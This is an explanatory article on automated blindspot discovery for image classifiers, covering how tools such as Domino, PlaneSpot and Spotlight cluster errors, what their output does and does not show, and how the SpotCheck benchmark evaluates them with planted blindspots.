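# Automated blindspot discovery for image classifiers, and how analysts interpret its output

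## What a blindspot is and what a discovery tool returns

Automated blindspot discovery is a way of testing image classifiers, which are models, now almost always neural networks, that take a picture and return a label such as "giraffe" or "collapsed lung". Developers usually measure a classifier's quality by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail on most pictures of one particular kind. This failure is called a blindspot. Discovery tools search the model's errors for blindspots and return sets of similar images. A person then has to look at the images and describe the failure in words, such as "the model misses giraffes at night". The tool does not establish whether that description is true.

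Much of the work on these tools covers one class of object at a time. A model's recall for giraffes, for example, is the share of test images containing a giraffe in which the model reports one. The only possible error on these images is a miss, so accuracy on them equals recall. Measuring only recall will not reveal false alarms, such as reporting a giraffe in an empty field, because they occur on images without giraffes.

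*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), a user study of discovery tools, explains the problem to participants with an example about tennis rackets. The model in the example is 86.6% accurate on photos of rackets with people in them and 41.2% accurate on photos of rackets without people. Its overall accuracy depends on the mix of the two. If nine racket photos in ten include a person, overall accuracy is about 82% (this figure, like the other worked sums below, is calculated here and does not come from the study). A developer who saw only the 82% would not know that the model misses most rackets photographed without people.

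*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveyed reported blindspots and found that the subgroup a model handled badly was often rare in the training data, like photos taken at night. In other cases the subgroup's training labels were unusually noisy, or the model had learned to rely on something that tends to accompany the object. Rackets usually appear with players, for example, so a model can do well on average by responding partly to the player.

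### Defining a blindspot

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, gave the definition that most of this literature can live with. Let $f$ be the classifier, $D$ a dataset of labelled images and $p$ a measure of performance such as recall. A blindspot is a set of images $\Psi \subset D$ that is coherent, meaning that one concept a person can understand unites its members, and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest:

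$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi)$$

A blindspot must be a coherent set of images, and the classifier must perform worse on it. If coherence weren't required, anyone could collect all the classifier's errors and report 0% accuracy on them, which would reveal nothing new. The drop in performance is required because a coherent set could otherwise be any kind of photo, including kinds the classifier handles well.

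The sign $\ll$ leaves open how much worse is "much worse". Eyuboglu and colleagues put in an explicit margin that depends on the application, and used 10 percentage points in their own experiments. Johnson and colleagues, who wanted to mark people's descriptions as right or wrong, worked with a performance gap. A hypothesis, in their sense, is a description in words of a group on which somebody believes the model underperforms. If $D$ is now the set of all images of one class and $\Phi$ the images in it that match the hypothesis, then

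$$\text{Gap}(f, \Phi) = \text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \Phi$$

and the hypothesis counts as correct when the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Their main analysis set $\tau = 0.2$, that is, 20 percentage points.

The two definitions differ slightly in their baseline, which can change whether a group counts as a blindspot. Plumb and colleagues compare the group with everything outside it, while Johnson and colleagues compare it with the whole class, including the group itself. When the group makes up a share $q$ of the class, the gap against the whole class is $(1-q)$ times the gap against the rest. For the rackets, the gap against the rest is 45.4 points. If a tenth of the photos lack people, the gap against the whole class is about 41 points, and the group easily counts as a blindspot. If six in ten lack people, the gap is about 18 points, and the same failure no longer counts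 as a blindspot even though it is much more common. Whether a group is a blindspot therefore depends on the chosen margin and baseline, and a report of one ought to give both.

### When nobody has labelled the subgroups

If every photo were labeled with whether it contains a person, finding the racket problem would take one line of code. Some of the best-known audits used labels in this way. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared commercial face-analysis systems across predefined groups and found the systems significantly less accurate on women with darker skin. Methods like Slice Finder and SliceLine automate the comparison for tabular data by searching the recorded attributes for combinations with high error rates, such as male and more than 90% occluded. As *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes, this approach depends on the data already including the right categories.

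Most image datasets lack labels for the conditions that might cause errors, partly because adding them takes a lot of work. To check whether a model misses stop signs in snow, someone has to go through the stop-sign photos and mark the snowy ones, then repeat this for fog, graffiti and every other suspected cause. Plumb and colleagues add that collecting the right labels requires a developer to anticipate every relevant kind of failure, and a developer who could do that would have little need for an automated search.

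Even when test images are labeled, the labels may not describe the attributes that matter most for accuracy. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) split medical test images by recorded attributes such as age and sex, then split them again with a discovery tool that had no access to those attributes. Accuracy differed far more between the tool's groups. In a skin-lesion dataset, the classifier was right on 5% of one discovered group, which held 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. Splitting by the recorded attributes revealed no comparable failure. The comparison probably overstates the tool's advantage somewhat, because the tool formed its groups partly from the classifier's own predictions. Where nearly all lesions are benign, the classifier will be wrong about almost every lesion in any cluster it flags as malignant, whatever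 the lesions look like. Still, on the chest X-rays, the discovered groups matched poorly with sex, age and ethnicity, which suggests that the attributes usually recorded for patients don't account for most of the variation in accuracy.

A discovery tool, as Plumb and colleagues define it, takes only a classifier and a set of images with ordinary class labels, not subgroup labels. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate approach. Experts list in advance the dimensions that matter (such as age, clothing colour and occlusion for pedestrians), another model fills in the labels, and the method searches the resulting table. Every group then comes with a description, but the search cannot find a failure along a dimension that nobody listed. Tools that don't use such a list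 avoid this limit, but their groups "may still be clinically opaque", according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging.

### Embeddings and CLIP

To group photos without labels, a program needs some measure of how alike two photos are. Tools compare embeddings rather than pixels, since moving the racket a little to the left changes thousands of pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from an image, and training tends to place images with similar content close together. Embeddings commonly come from the classifier itself, taken just before its final output, or from a separate network with broader training. In either case, the embeddings don't explain why two photos are close. Both may show a racket on a chair, or they may have similar lighting, or they may be close for some reason that no one would think to name.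 Gannamaneni and colleagues' main complaint about embedding-based tools is that it is often unclear which concept the photos in a group are supposed to share.

CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, using one network for each. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They built it at OpenAI from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusts both networks so that the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs point in similar directions (a high cosine similarity) while those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairings point apart. With $N = 32{,}768$, each step includes more than a billion false pairings. After training, anyone can type a phrase and rank photos by how close their embeddings are to that of the phrase. Blindspot discovery uses CLIP both to embed images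 for grouping and to fetch images that match a hypothesis. However, Johnson and colleagues point to evidence that CLIP treats a phrase much like a bag of separate words, so a search for "tennis rackets without people" may well return images with people.

### From a set of images to a statement about the model

A discovery tool returns an ordered list of image sets, starting with those it ranks as most important. Papers call these sets slices, but "candidate group" is a safer name because a set may not match a blindspot. A candidate group usually includes both errors and images the classifier got right, although some newer tools, such as *CB-SLICE* (2026), build groups only from errors. Some tools, including Domino, also propose a phrase to describe each group, but most leave that to the user.

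A person then looks at the group, typically its top 20 or so images, and writes a hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues asked for descriptions that capture a single concept and let a stranger decide quickly whether a new photo fits. "Small tennis rackets" fails this test because "small" has no clear cutoff, so they suggest "tennis rackets designed for children" instead.

People then repeat the description as a fact about the model. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that runs a tool on dash-cam photos and concludes that its detector fails on stop signs in snow. The company might send cars out to collect more snowy footage, or delay the launch in cold regions. If the detector actually works as well in snow as in other conditions, the money is wasted, and retraining on the new footage may even make the model worse for other groups. In their study, with the 20-point threshold, only about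 half of the descriptions they could check were correct.

The company's conclusion goes further than the tool's output. The study's instructions contrast a model's accuracy on all the dataset's photos of rackets without people with its accuracy on 20 images that an algorithm returned. The instructions correctly describe the first as much more informative, but the tool provides only the second.

### Five claims in one sentence

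Somebody who says "the model has a blindspot for rackets without people" may mean any of the following.

1. The classifier got these particular photos wrong.
2. Its accuracy is lower on all the photos in the dataset that show a racket and no person.
3. Its accuracy is also lower on such photos from elsewhere, taken by other people with other cameras.
4. The absence of a person causes the errors.
5. This group, with the others that the tool returned, makes up all of the model's blindspots.

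A tool's raw output directly supports only a claim about the particular photos it returns. Even that claim depends on the labels being right, since a mislabelled photo makes a correct answer look like an error.

The claim about the whole dataset is the one that makes something a blindspot under the definition above, and a piece of algebra from Gannamaneni and colleagues shows what it would take. Write $S$ for the images that truly fit the description, $C$ for the images in the returned group, $e$ for an error, and $r$ for the share of $S$ that ended up in $C$. Then

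$$p(e \mid S) = r \, p(e \mid C, S) + (1 - r) \, p(e \mid \text{not } C, S)$$

Suppose 500 photos in the dataset show a racket without a person, the tool returns 20 of them, and the classifier gets all 20 wrong. Then $r$ is 0.04, and the error rate on all 500 could be anywhere from 4% to 100%, because nobody has checked the other 480. Checking them would give the actual rate.

The tool can't show that accuracy will also be lower on photos from elsewhere, because it never had those photos. Eyuboglu and colleagues formally assume that training, validation and test images all come from one distribution, which is reasonable for a benchmark but doubtful for a classifier in a car that leaves the town where its dash-cam photos were taken. If the dataset's photos of lone rackets are mostly old snapshots of cluttered rooms, the accuracy gap might vanish on photos from a sports shop's catalogue.

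Photos without people differ from photos with people in many other ways, so the missing person may not be the cause of the errors. For example, many photos of rackets without people would also fit "photos of tennis rackets taken inside of a residence", one of the sample descriptions in the study's instructions. Showing that the missing person matters would require adding or removing a person while keeping the rest of the picture fixed, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, the model depends on the person's presence or absence, which researchers call reliance. Rackets without people can be a real blindspot without reliance, even if pasting a player into the picture would not help. A company that only wants to keep its cars out of the snow can act on the drop in accuracy without knowing the reason. A company that wants to fix the detector has more need to know the cause, because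 if the problem is dim winter light, training on a thousand photos of snow at noon may do little.

Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can list every coherent subset of a real dataset and test each one, so for an ordinary model we don't know the full set of blindspots or what share of them a tool has missed. The length of the tool's list doesn't show how many it missed. Bissoto and colleagues always had their tool produce 15 groups, and Johnson and colleagues took the top four for each object, so in both cases the researchers had fixed the number before the tool examined any images.

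## How clustering tools propose blindspots: Domino and PlaneSpot

Domino and PlaneSpot both look for blindspots by clustering labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Each tool represents the images as embeddings, adds some information about the classifier's predictions, and groups images that are close together. It then ranks the groups, with the worst errors first. The tools differ at almost every step, so an analyst who runs both on the same classifier may see quite different images.

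### Domino

Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on a commercial system that a developer can only query. It first computes a CLIP embedding for every photo. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays badly, so for those they trained similar networks on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. When an embedding has more than 256 numbers, Domino shortens it to 128 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

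The clustering step assumes that every photo belongs to one of $\bar{k}$ hidden groups. Each group has a region of the embedding space where its photos lie, a mix of correct labels and a mix of predictions. The region is a Gaussian, a cloud that is densest at its centre and has its own spread along each dimension. Domino looks for the groups that make the observed embeddings, labels and predictions most probable, which means maximising

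$$\ell = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} \pi_j \; \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j) \; \big[\, p_j(y_i) \; \hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i) \,\big]^{\gamma}$$

The outer sum runs over the photos and the inner sum over the groups. For photo $i$ and group $j$, the terms are:

- $\pi_j$, the share of all photos that belong to the group;
- $\mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$, the density of the group's cloud, with centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, at the photo's embedding $z_i$, which is high when the photo resembles the group's typical photo;
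- $p_j(y_i)$, the share of the group's photos with the same correct label $y_i$ as this one;
- $\hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i)$, the share for which the classifier gives the same prediction $\hat{y}_i$ as for this one.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight Domino gives the label and the prediction relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$. The exponent has to be large because the embedding's density is a product of 128 factors, one per dimension, so small differences in each factor compound. Suppose Domino has a daytime group of giraffe photos, of which the classifier misses a tenth, and a night group of the same size, of which it misses nine tenths. For a photo with a missed giraffe, the prediction term favours the night group by 9 to 1 when $\gamma = 1$, and by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1, when $\gamma = 10$. Even then, the photo would go to the daytime group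 if its density there were about 19% higher in every dimension. Eyuboglu and colleagues had also tried adding the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) to the embedding as an extra dimension and running a standard clustering method. That often failed to find underperforming groups, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

Raising $\gamma$ makes the errors within each group more uniform, and lowering it makes the photos in each group look more alike. The Domino paper advises lowering $\gamma$ when the groups seem incoherent and raising it when the groups aren't underperforming. Users therefore choose the setting by looking at the output, and the procedure includes no test of which setting is right.

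Domino fits the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each photo is to belong to each group and recomputing the groups from those estimates. When the groups started from clusters of embeddings, they mixed misses with correct answers. Domino therefore starts each group almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that sorts images by correct label and predicted label, so that one group begins with misses and another with correct detections.

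Many of the fitted groups consist mostly of photos that the classifier got right. Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those with the largest value of

$$\sum_{c} |\hat{p}_c - p_c|$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the group's photos whose correct label is $c$ and $\hat{p}_c$ the share that the classifier labels $c$. If every photo in a group shows a giraffe and the classifier reports one in 40% of them, the score is $|0.4 - 1| + |0.6 - 0| = 1.2$, out of a possible 2. The number of photos in the group plays no part. The score also has a hole in it: if half the photos showed giraffes, half did not, and the classifier got every single one wrong, both mixes would be 50:50 and the score would be zero. The confusion-matrix start makes such a group unlikely.

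Finally, Domino attaches a phrase to each group. It averages the embeddings of the group's photos and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, since otherwise the best description of a group of giraffes would usually be "giraffe". It then compares the result with the text embeddings of a long list of phrases and returns the closest. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes, each phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays, the list contained about 160,000 texts from physicians' reports. Domino always returns a phrase, even for an incoherent group, and it doesn't check the classifier's accuracy on the photos that fit the phrase.

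### PlaneSpot

Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot around the idea that clustering is easier in few dimensions. It handles one class at a time. For the giraffe class, for example, it takes each giraffe photo's activations from the classifier's last layer before the output, and the classifier's confidence that the photo contains a giraffe. Low confidence means the classifier missed the giraffe or nearly did.

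PlaneSpot then compresses the activations to two numbers per photo, using a program called scvis that biologists use to identify cell types. It combines t-SNE, a technique for drawing maps that keep near neighbours near, with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The authors chose it because their problem resembles the biologists': both involve finding what may be a small group of points among many in a space of high dimension. The result is a flat map of the giraffe photos, with both coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To these PlaneSpot appends a third coordinate, the confidence $h_i$ multiplied by a weight $w$:

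$$r_i = (\bar{s}_{i1},\ \bar{s}_{i2},\ w\,h_i), \qquad w = 0.025$$

PlaneSpot clusters these points with an ordinary Gaussian mixture and chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes every extra parameter.

With $w = 0.025$, a giraffe that the classifier is sure of and one that it misses completely lie at most 0.025 apart on the third axis, confidence, while the map is 1 unit wide. Plumb and colleagues tuned the weight on 20 models in which they had planted blindspots. Even this small weight on confidence raised the share of blindspots that PlaneSpot recovered from 57% to 95%. At $w = 0.1$ it recovered 87%. They could tune the weight because they knew what the blindspots were, which a developer with an ordinary model does not.

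PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 20 photos with 12 errors scores $0.6 \times 12 = 7.2$, while a cluster of 100 photos with 30 errors scores $0.3 \times 30 = 9$ and ranks first. Domino would rank the cluster of 20 first, because Domino's score for photos of a single class is twice the error rate. PlaneSpot's rule makes sense for a developer who wants to fix as many errors as possible, but it doesn't account for the classifier's performance on the rest of the class. A cluster of 1,000 giraffe photos with 100 errors scores 10, which ranks it above both of the others. If the classifier misses 10% of all giraffes, that cluster has the same error rate as the whole class, so it isn't a blindspot. This matters because people tend to look only at the top of the list.

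### The design choices of GEORGE, Spotlight and Barlow

Domino and PlaneSpot borrowed from earlier tools. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, mainly to build a better classifier. GEORGE clusters each class into presumed subclasses, then uses the clusters in training to raise accuracy on the worst subclass, which rose by up to 22 percentage points. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spotlight, which searches the classifier's last hidden layer for a connected region where the classifier performs badly. The region is a round Gaussian with a minimum size, which stops it from shrinking onto a handful of images the classifier gets badly wrong. Barlow (Singla and colleagues, 2021) instead sorts images with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no thresholds on single features. Its features come from a classifier trained to withstand small changes to its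 input designed to fool it.

| Tool | Embedding | Reduction | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Classifier's own | UMAP (a mapping technique similar to t-SNE), to at most two dimensions | Gaussian clusters within each class |
| Spotlight | Classifier's own | None | One round Gaussian at a time, placed where the loss is high |
| Barlow | That of a classifier trained to resist malicious changes | None | Leaves of a decision tree |
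| Domino | CLIP | Principal components, to 128 dimensions | Gaussian clusters fitted together with labels and predictions |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own | scvis, to two dimensions | Gaussian clusters on the map plus confidence |

Spotlight relies on the loss, so it can group a missed giraffe with a giraffe reported in an empty field when both have the same loss. Domino tends to keep these errors apart. Spotlight also returns only the high-loss regions it finds, while Domino and PlaneSpot assign every photo to a group.

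### Domino's own evaluation

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on classifiers whose blindspots they already knew. They built 1,235 test cases: 984 with ordinary photos, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. In each, they planted a blindspot by making a subclass rare in the training data (1% to 10% of its class), mislabelling 1% to 30% of a subclass's images, or selecting images so that the label correlated with another attribute, as blond hair might with being a woman. They then trained a classifier and kept the case if accuracy on the planted group was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere.

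The tools formed their groups on one set of images and were scored on another. The measure was precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted blindspot. Each blindspot was scored using its best-matching group, which is generous because a real user doesn't know which group that is. The measure also doesn't penalize a group for covering only part of a blindspot. For a planted blindspot of people wearing glasses, Plumb and colleagues noticed that Domino returned men wearing glasses, which would get a perfect score but might lead a user to suspect gender bias.

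This setup tests only one of the five claims set out earlier, the one about the whole dataset, which is that a group leads to a kind of image on which accuracy is lower. A trained classifier may also have blindspots that nobody planted, and the scoring doesn't count those when a tool finds them. To limit this problem, the evaluation also used simulated classifiers, with predictions drawn at random to be right 40% of the time on the planted group and 75% of the time on other photos. Errors outside the group were scattered so that no other blindspot was likely.

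Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 planted blindspots, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools. Experiments that varied the embedding and the clustering separately explain more than this total does.

The Domino paper compared embeddings while keeping the clustering the same. On photos with simulated classifiers, CLIP reached a precision of 0.57, which was 9 points above BiT, an image-only network, and 23 points above a network with random weights. With real trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. The GEORGE paper also found that clustering BiT embeddings worked better than clustering the classifier's own on a collection of celebrity portraits. These results seem to count against PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's own activations, though the gap was much smaller when the planted blindspot came from a correlation.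 A classifier that uses long hair to recognise women has to represent long hair somewhere, so its activations can separate the photos where the shortcut fails. Plumb and colleagues found the reverse ordering on synthetic images of coloured shapes, where Domino recovered more blindspots with the classifier's activations than with CLIP. The best embedding seems to depend on the images and on the kind of failure, which a developer usually can't know in advance.

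Domino's clustering was clearly better for rare and mislabelled subclasses in photos, with a precision of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method. On correlations, however, it did worse than a crude baseline that sorts the images into the cells of the confusion matrix and returns each cell as a group. If a classifier relies on long hair to recognise women, most of the women it misses have short hair, so the misses alone already form a fairly good group. Correlations made up 520 of the 984 photo cases, so the baseline beat Domino on the most common type of case.

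For photos, Domino's top phrase contained the name of the planted blindspot or a dictionary synonym in 34.7% of cases with rare subclasses, 41.0% of those with correlations and 39.0% of those with mislabelled subclasses. The right name was in the top ten phrases in 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% of cases, respectively. These results are far better than chance, since Domino ranked thousands of phrases, but the test was favourable because each planted blindspot had a name to find. A blindspot such as "rackets without people" has no such name, and phrases made of "a photo of" plus one word can't express an absence.

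### The manifold-compactness method

Coherence enters Domino only indirectly, through the Gaussian clouds and the choice of $\gamma$. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, gave it a formula and optimised it directly. They link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding, setting $q_{ij} = 1$ if image $j$ is one of the ten nearest to image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a group $\hat{S}$ is then

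$$MC(\hat{S}) = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}|} \sum_{i,j \in \hat{S}} q_{ij}$$

or, in words, how many of a member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the group, on average. The method gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i} w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

where $l_i$ is the classifier's loss on image $i$. The first sum rewards images that the classifier gets badly wrong and the second rewards picking neighbours together, with $\lambda$ as the exchange rate between them. The images with the largest weights form the group, and the user can remove them and run the method again to find another. The group no longer has to look like a round or oval cloud, since a chain of neighbours can bend. Because the method needs only a loss, it also works on tasks other than classification, such as locating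 pedestrians in street scenes.

The user fixes the size of the group in advance through $\alpha$, so the size doesn't indicate how common the failure is. Yu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5% of the images for small datasets and 1% for larger ones. The group's accuracy depends heavily on this choice. When a classifier was tested on photos of blond people, which it should label as blond, its accuracy on the group was 19% with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 68% with $\alpha = 0.3$, compared with 76% on all the photos.

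Yu and colleagues compared their method with the older tools on 886 publicly released cases from the Domino benchmark. Its precision-at-10 was 47% on correlations, 61% on rare subclasses and 61% on mislabelled ones, against 36%, 53% and 52% for Domino, which beat Spotlight and PlaneSpot on all three. PlaneSpot may have scored poorly partly because Yu and colleagues appear to have given every tool CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot is designed to use the classifier's own. They also found that the classifier does better on some groups labelled as blindspots in the released benchmark than it does overall. They kept only the worst group in each case, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

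Their method also had the highest compactness in every comparison, but this is weak evidence because the method maximises compactness. The sampled photos are a little more persuasive. For the blond category, all five photos they show from their own group are of men, compared with a little over half of those from Domino's. When they added the validation photos of blond men to the training data (together with a second discovered group) and retrained, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 38% to 60%, compared with 42% after adding the same number of random photos. They did not retrain on photos chosen with Domino's help, so it isn't clear how much of that gain depended on the new method. The extra running time is small, with their method taking 39 seconds for about 3,000 photos and Domino taking 1.3.

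### When errors do not form clean clusters

These clustering tools all assume that the errors belonging to a blindspot lie close together in the chosen embedding, and that each cluster corresponds to one concept. Plumb and colleagues checked the first assumption by drawing PlaneSpot's maps for blindspots that earlier papers had reported. Most were visible, but some did not form a single cluster. Photos of frisbees without dogs or people, a known weakness of one classifier, appeared as scattered outliers. Photos of ties without people formed a visible region, but cats wearing ties lay apart from the rest, so a tool would probably return them separately and leave the user to join the two groups. A blindspot that Barlow had found for ImageNet's tiger cat class did not show up on the map at all.

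Errors can also fade out gradually. In photos of baseball gloves, the classifier's confidence fell steadily towards a region of people with gloves away from any baseball field. The photos just outside that region also had low confidence, and nearly all of them were taken on baseball fields. Domino's likelihood cannot represent this gradient within a group, because multiplying its terms assumes that a photo's position in the embedding space gives no further information about whether the classifier gets it wrong. The exact boundary the tool draws therefore affects both the group's error rate and how a person would describe the group. This adds to the bias from letting errors help form the group.

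Domino and PlaneSpot treat each cluster as one concept, but a cluster can merge several blindspots. Plumb and colleagues measured this on synthetic images with planted blindspots. Among the blindspots that each tool missed, an average of 57% of the images for PlaneSpot and 36% for Domino had ended up in a merged group. In eight of the ten models where PlaneSpot merged blindspots most, the blindspots were easy to tell apart by eye on its own map, so the error came from the clustering step rather than the embedding.

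Even a clean cluster full of errors may contain no classifier failures, because the labels can be wrong. On the map for tench, a kind of fish, one area had an average confidence of about 10%, but the photos there were mislabelled. Either ranking rule would put such a cluster near the top.

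## Testing the tools on models with planted blindspots: SpotCheck

A tool that returns three convincing groups may have found all of a model's blindspots or only a few of them. Checking this requires a complete list of the blindspots, which nobody has for an ordinary model. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces its own discovery tool, states, "Error slices have no ground truths," and reports finding no standard way to evaluate such tools.

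Earlier evaluations avoided this problem in one of two ways. Some measured only the size and error rate of the groups a tool returned, not whether the images in a group had anything in common. Others, including the evaluation of Domino, checked whether a tool recovered a blindspot that researchers had planted or already reported. These could not show whether a group that matched no known blindspot was a false alarm or a real but unrecorded blindspot.

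Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, a program that draws its own images and trains classifiers on them, so the researchers know every blindspot in advance. It is the most direct test of the claim that a tool's groups cover all of a model's blindspots. It also helps test the claim about the whole dataset, because a group counts as correct only if most of its images are of a kind the classifier fails on.

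### How SpotCheck plants a blindspot

Each image shows a few shapes, and the classifier has to predict whether one of them is a square. There may also be a rectangle, a circle or a piece of text. An object can be normal or small, blue or orange, solid or striped, and the background can be white or grey, clean or speckled. For each dataset, the program picks six to eight of these features to vary and fixes the rest. Each varying feature takes one of its two values at random.

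A blindspot is defined by five to seven feature values. For example, the background is speckled, a square is present, the square is orange, the square is striped, and text is present. The values may also include whether the square is above or below the middle of the image. Each value roughly halves the number of matching images, so a blindspot with five values covers about one image in 32 and one with seven covers about one in 128 (calculated for this report).

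To plant the blindspot, Plumb and colleagues gave the wrong label to every training image inside it. The classifier, a small standard network called ResNet-18, then learned to predict "no square" for those images. The test images kept their correct labels. The researchers trained 100 models this way, each with one to three blindspots, and checked that accuracy was about 99% outside the blindspots and close to zero inside them. With so few errors outside the planted blindspots, the models were very unlikely to have others.

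Even with complete control over the images, there can be more than one correct way to list a model's blindspots. Suppose a classifier fails on all orange squares and on blue striped squares. "Striped squares" and "solid orange squares" would together describe exactly the same failures. A tool that returned those two groups would find every failing image but still score zero. SpotCheck avoids this by making any two blindspots in a model differ on at least two features. The blindspots in an ordinary model may not differ this way, so two different lists may both be right.

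### Four measures on one invented example

Write $B$ for a true blindspot and $G$ for a group that the tool returned. Blindspot precision is the share of the group's images that lie in the blindspot:

$$\text{precision}(G, B) = \frac{|G \cap B|}{|G|}$$

The group belongs to the blindspot if this share reaches a threshold $\lambda_p$, which was 0.8 in the experiments with shapes. Blindspot recall is the share of the blindspot's images that turn up in groups belonging to it:

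$$\text{recall}(B) = \frac{|U \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Here $U$ is the union of all the groups that belong to $B$. Plumb and colleagues pool the groups because a person who sees one group of zebras with people and another of zebras without people can work out that the problem is zebras. The tool covers a blindspot if recall reaches a second threshold, $\lambda_r$, also 0.8. The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that the tool covers, and the false discovery rate is the share of its groups that belong to no true blindspot.

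Suppose a classifier misses giraffes at night (100 photos in the test set) and giraffes behind fences (50 other photos), and has no other blindspots. A tool returns four groups, in this order:

| Group | Photos | At night | Behind a fence | Neither | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0.90 (night) |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 0.50 (fence) |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 27 | 3 | 0.90 (fence) |
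| 4 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0.89 (night) |

Groups 1 and 4 belong to the night blindspot and together hold 85 of its 100 photos. That is a recall of 0.85, high enough to count the blindspot as covered. Group 3 belongs to the fence blindspot but holds only 27 of its 50 photos, and a recall of 0.54 is too low. The tool has therefore covered one of the two blindspots, for a discovery rate of 0.5. Group 2 belongs to neither blindspot, so it counts as a false discovery even though 32 of its 40 photos come from real blindspots. With one false discovery among four groups, the false discovery rate is 0.25.

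With both thresholds lowered to 0.5, group 2 belongs to the fence blindspot, and groups 2 and 3 together hold 47 of its 50 photos. The discovery rate becomes 1 and the false discovery rate becomes 0. The tool's output hasn't changed, so a discovery rate means little without its thresholds.

The published false discovery rates are also somewhat more favorable to the tools than the definition suggests. Plumb and colleagues counted false discoveries only down to the last group on the list needed to reach the discovery rate, and they left out models in which the tool had covered no blindspot.

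### Results on shapes and on photographs

Plumb and colleagues tested Barlow, Spotlight, Domino and their own PlaneSpot. They tuned one setting of each tool on 20 extra models, gave each tool only test images that contain a square, and let it return at most ten groups.

They then ran a similar experiment on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with labels for 80 kinds of object. The classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. A blindspot was either one kind of object, such as zebras, or a kind of object with or without another, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. They again planted the blindspots with wrong labels. Because the task is harder on photos, they lowered both thresholds to 0.5. In a smaller experiment on OpenImages, another photo collection, the classifiers had to tell birds from other animals. Every blindspot was one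 kind of bird, and the recall threshold was 0.3.

| Tool | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The discovery rates have standard errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. False discovery rates could not be measured for the photographs because a network trained on real photos has blindspots besides the planted ones. If a tool returned one of those, the researchers could not tell it from a false alarm.

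The best tool covered nearly nine in ten blindspots on shapes but only about half on COCO, even though the COCO thresholds made blindspots easier to cover. Plumb and colleagues warn against reading the SpotCheck numbers as an estimate of how a tool will do on realistic images. The low false discovery rates on shapes call for at least as much caution. Ordinary classifiers make many errors outside their blindspots, but the shape classifiers made almost none, so a tool had few stray errors from which to form a misleading group.

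The ranking of the tools isn't stable either. Spotlight beat Domino on shapes but lost to it badly on COCO. On Domino's benchmark, Yu and colleagues usually found Domino ahead of Spotlight and Spotlight ahead of PlaneSpot, the reverse of their order on shapes. The two tests differ in many ways. In Domino's benchmark, each model has one planted blindspot, and tools are scored by precision-at-10, which ignores how much of the blindspot they cover. PlaneSpot's good results also come from its own designers, who tested it on models similar to those they tuned it on, although they tuned the other tools in the same way.

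### What makes a blindspot harder to find

Because Plumb and colleagues chose the features of each model at random, they could examine which ones made the tools fail. As the number of blindspots in a model rose from one to three, all four tools covered a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. This affects how to read earlier results, most of which came from models with a single planted blindspot. Every tool except Spotlight also covered fewer of the narrower blindspots, those defined by seven feature values rather than five.

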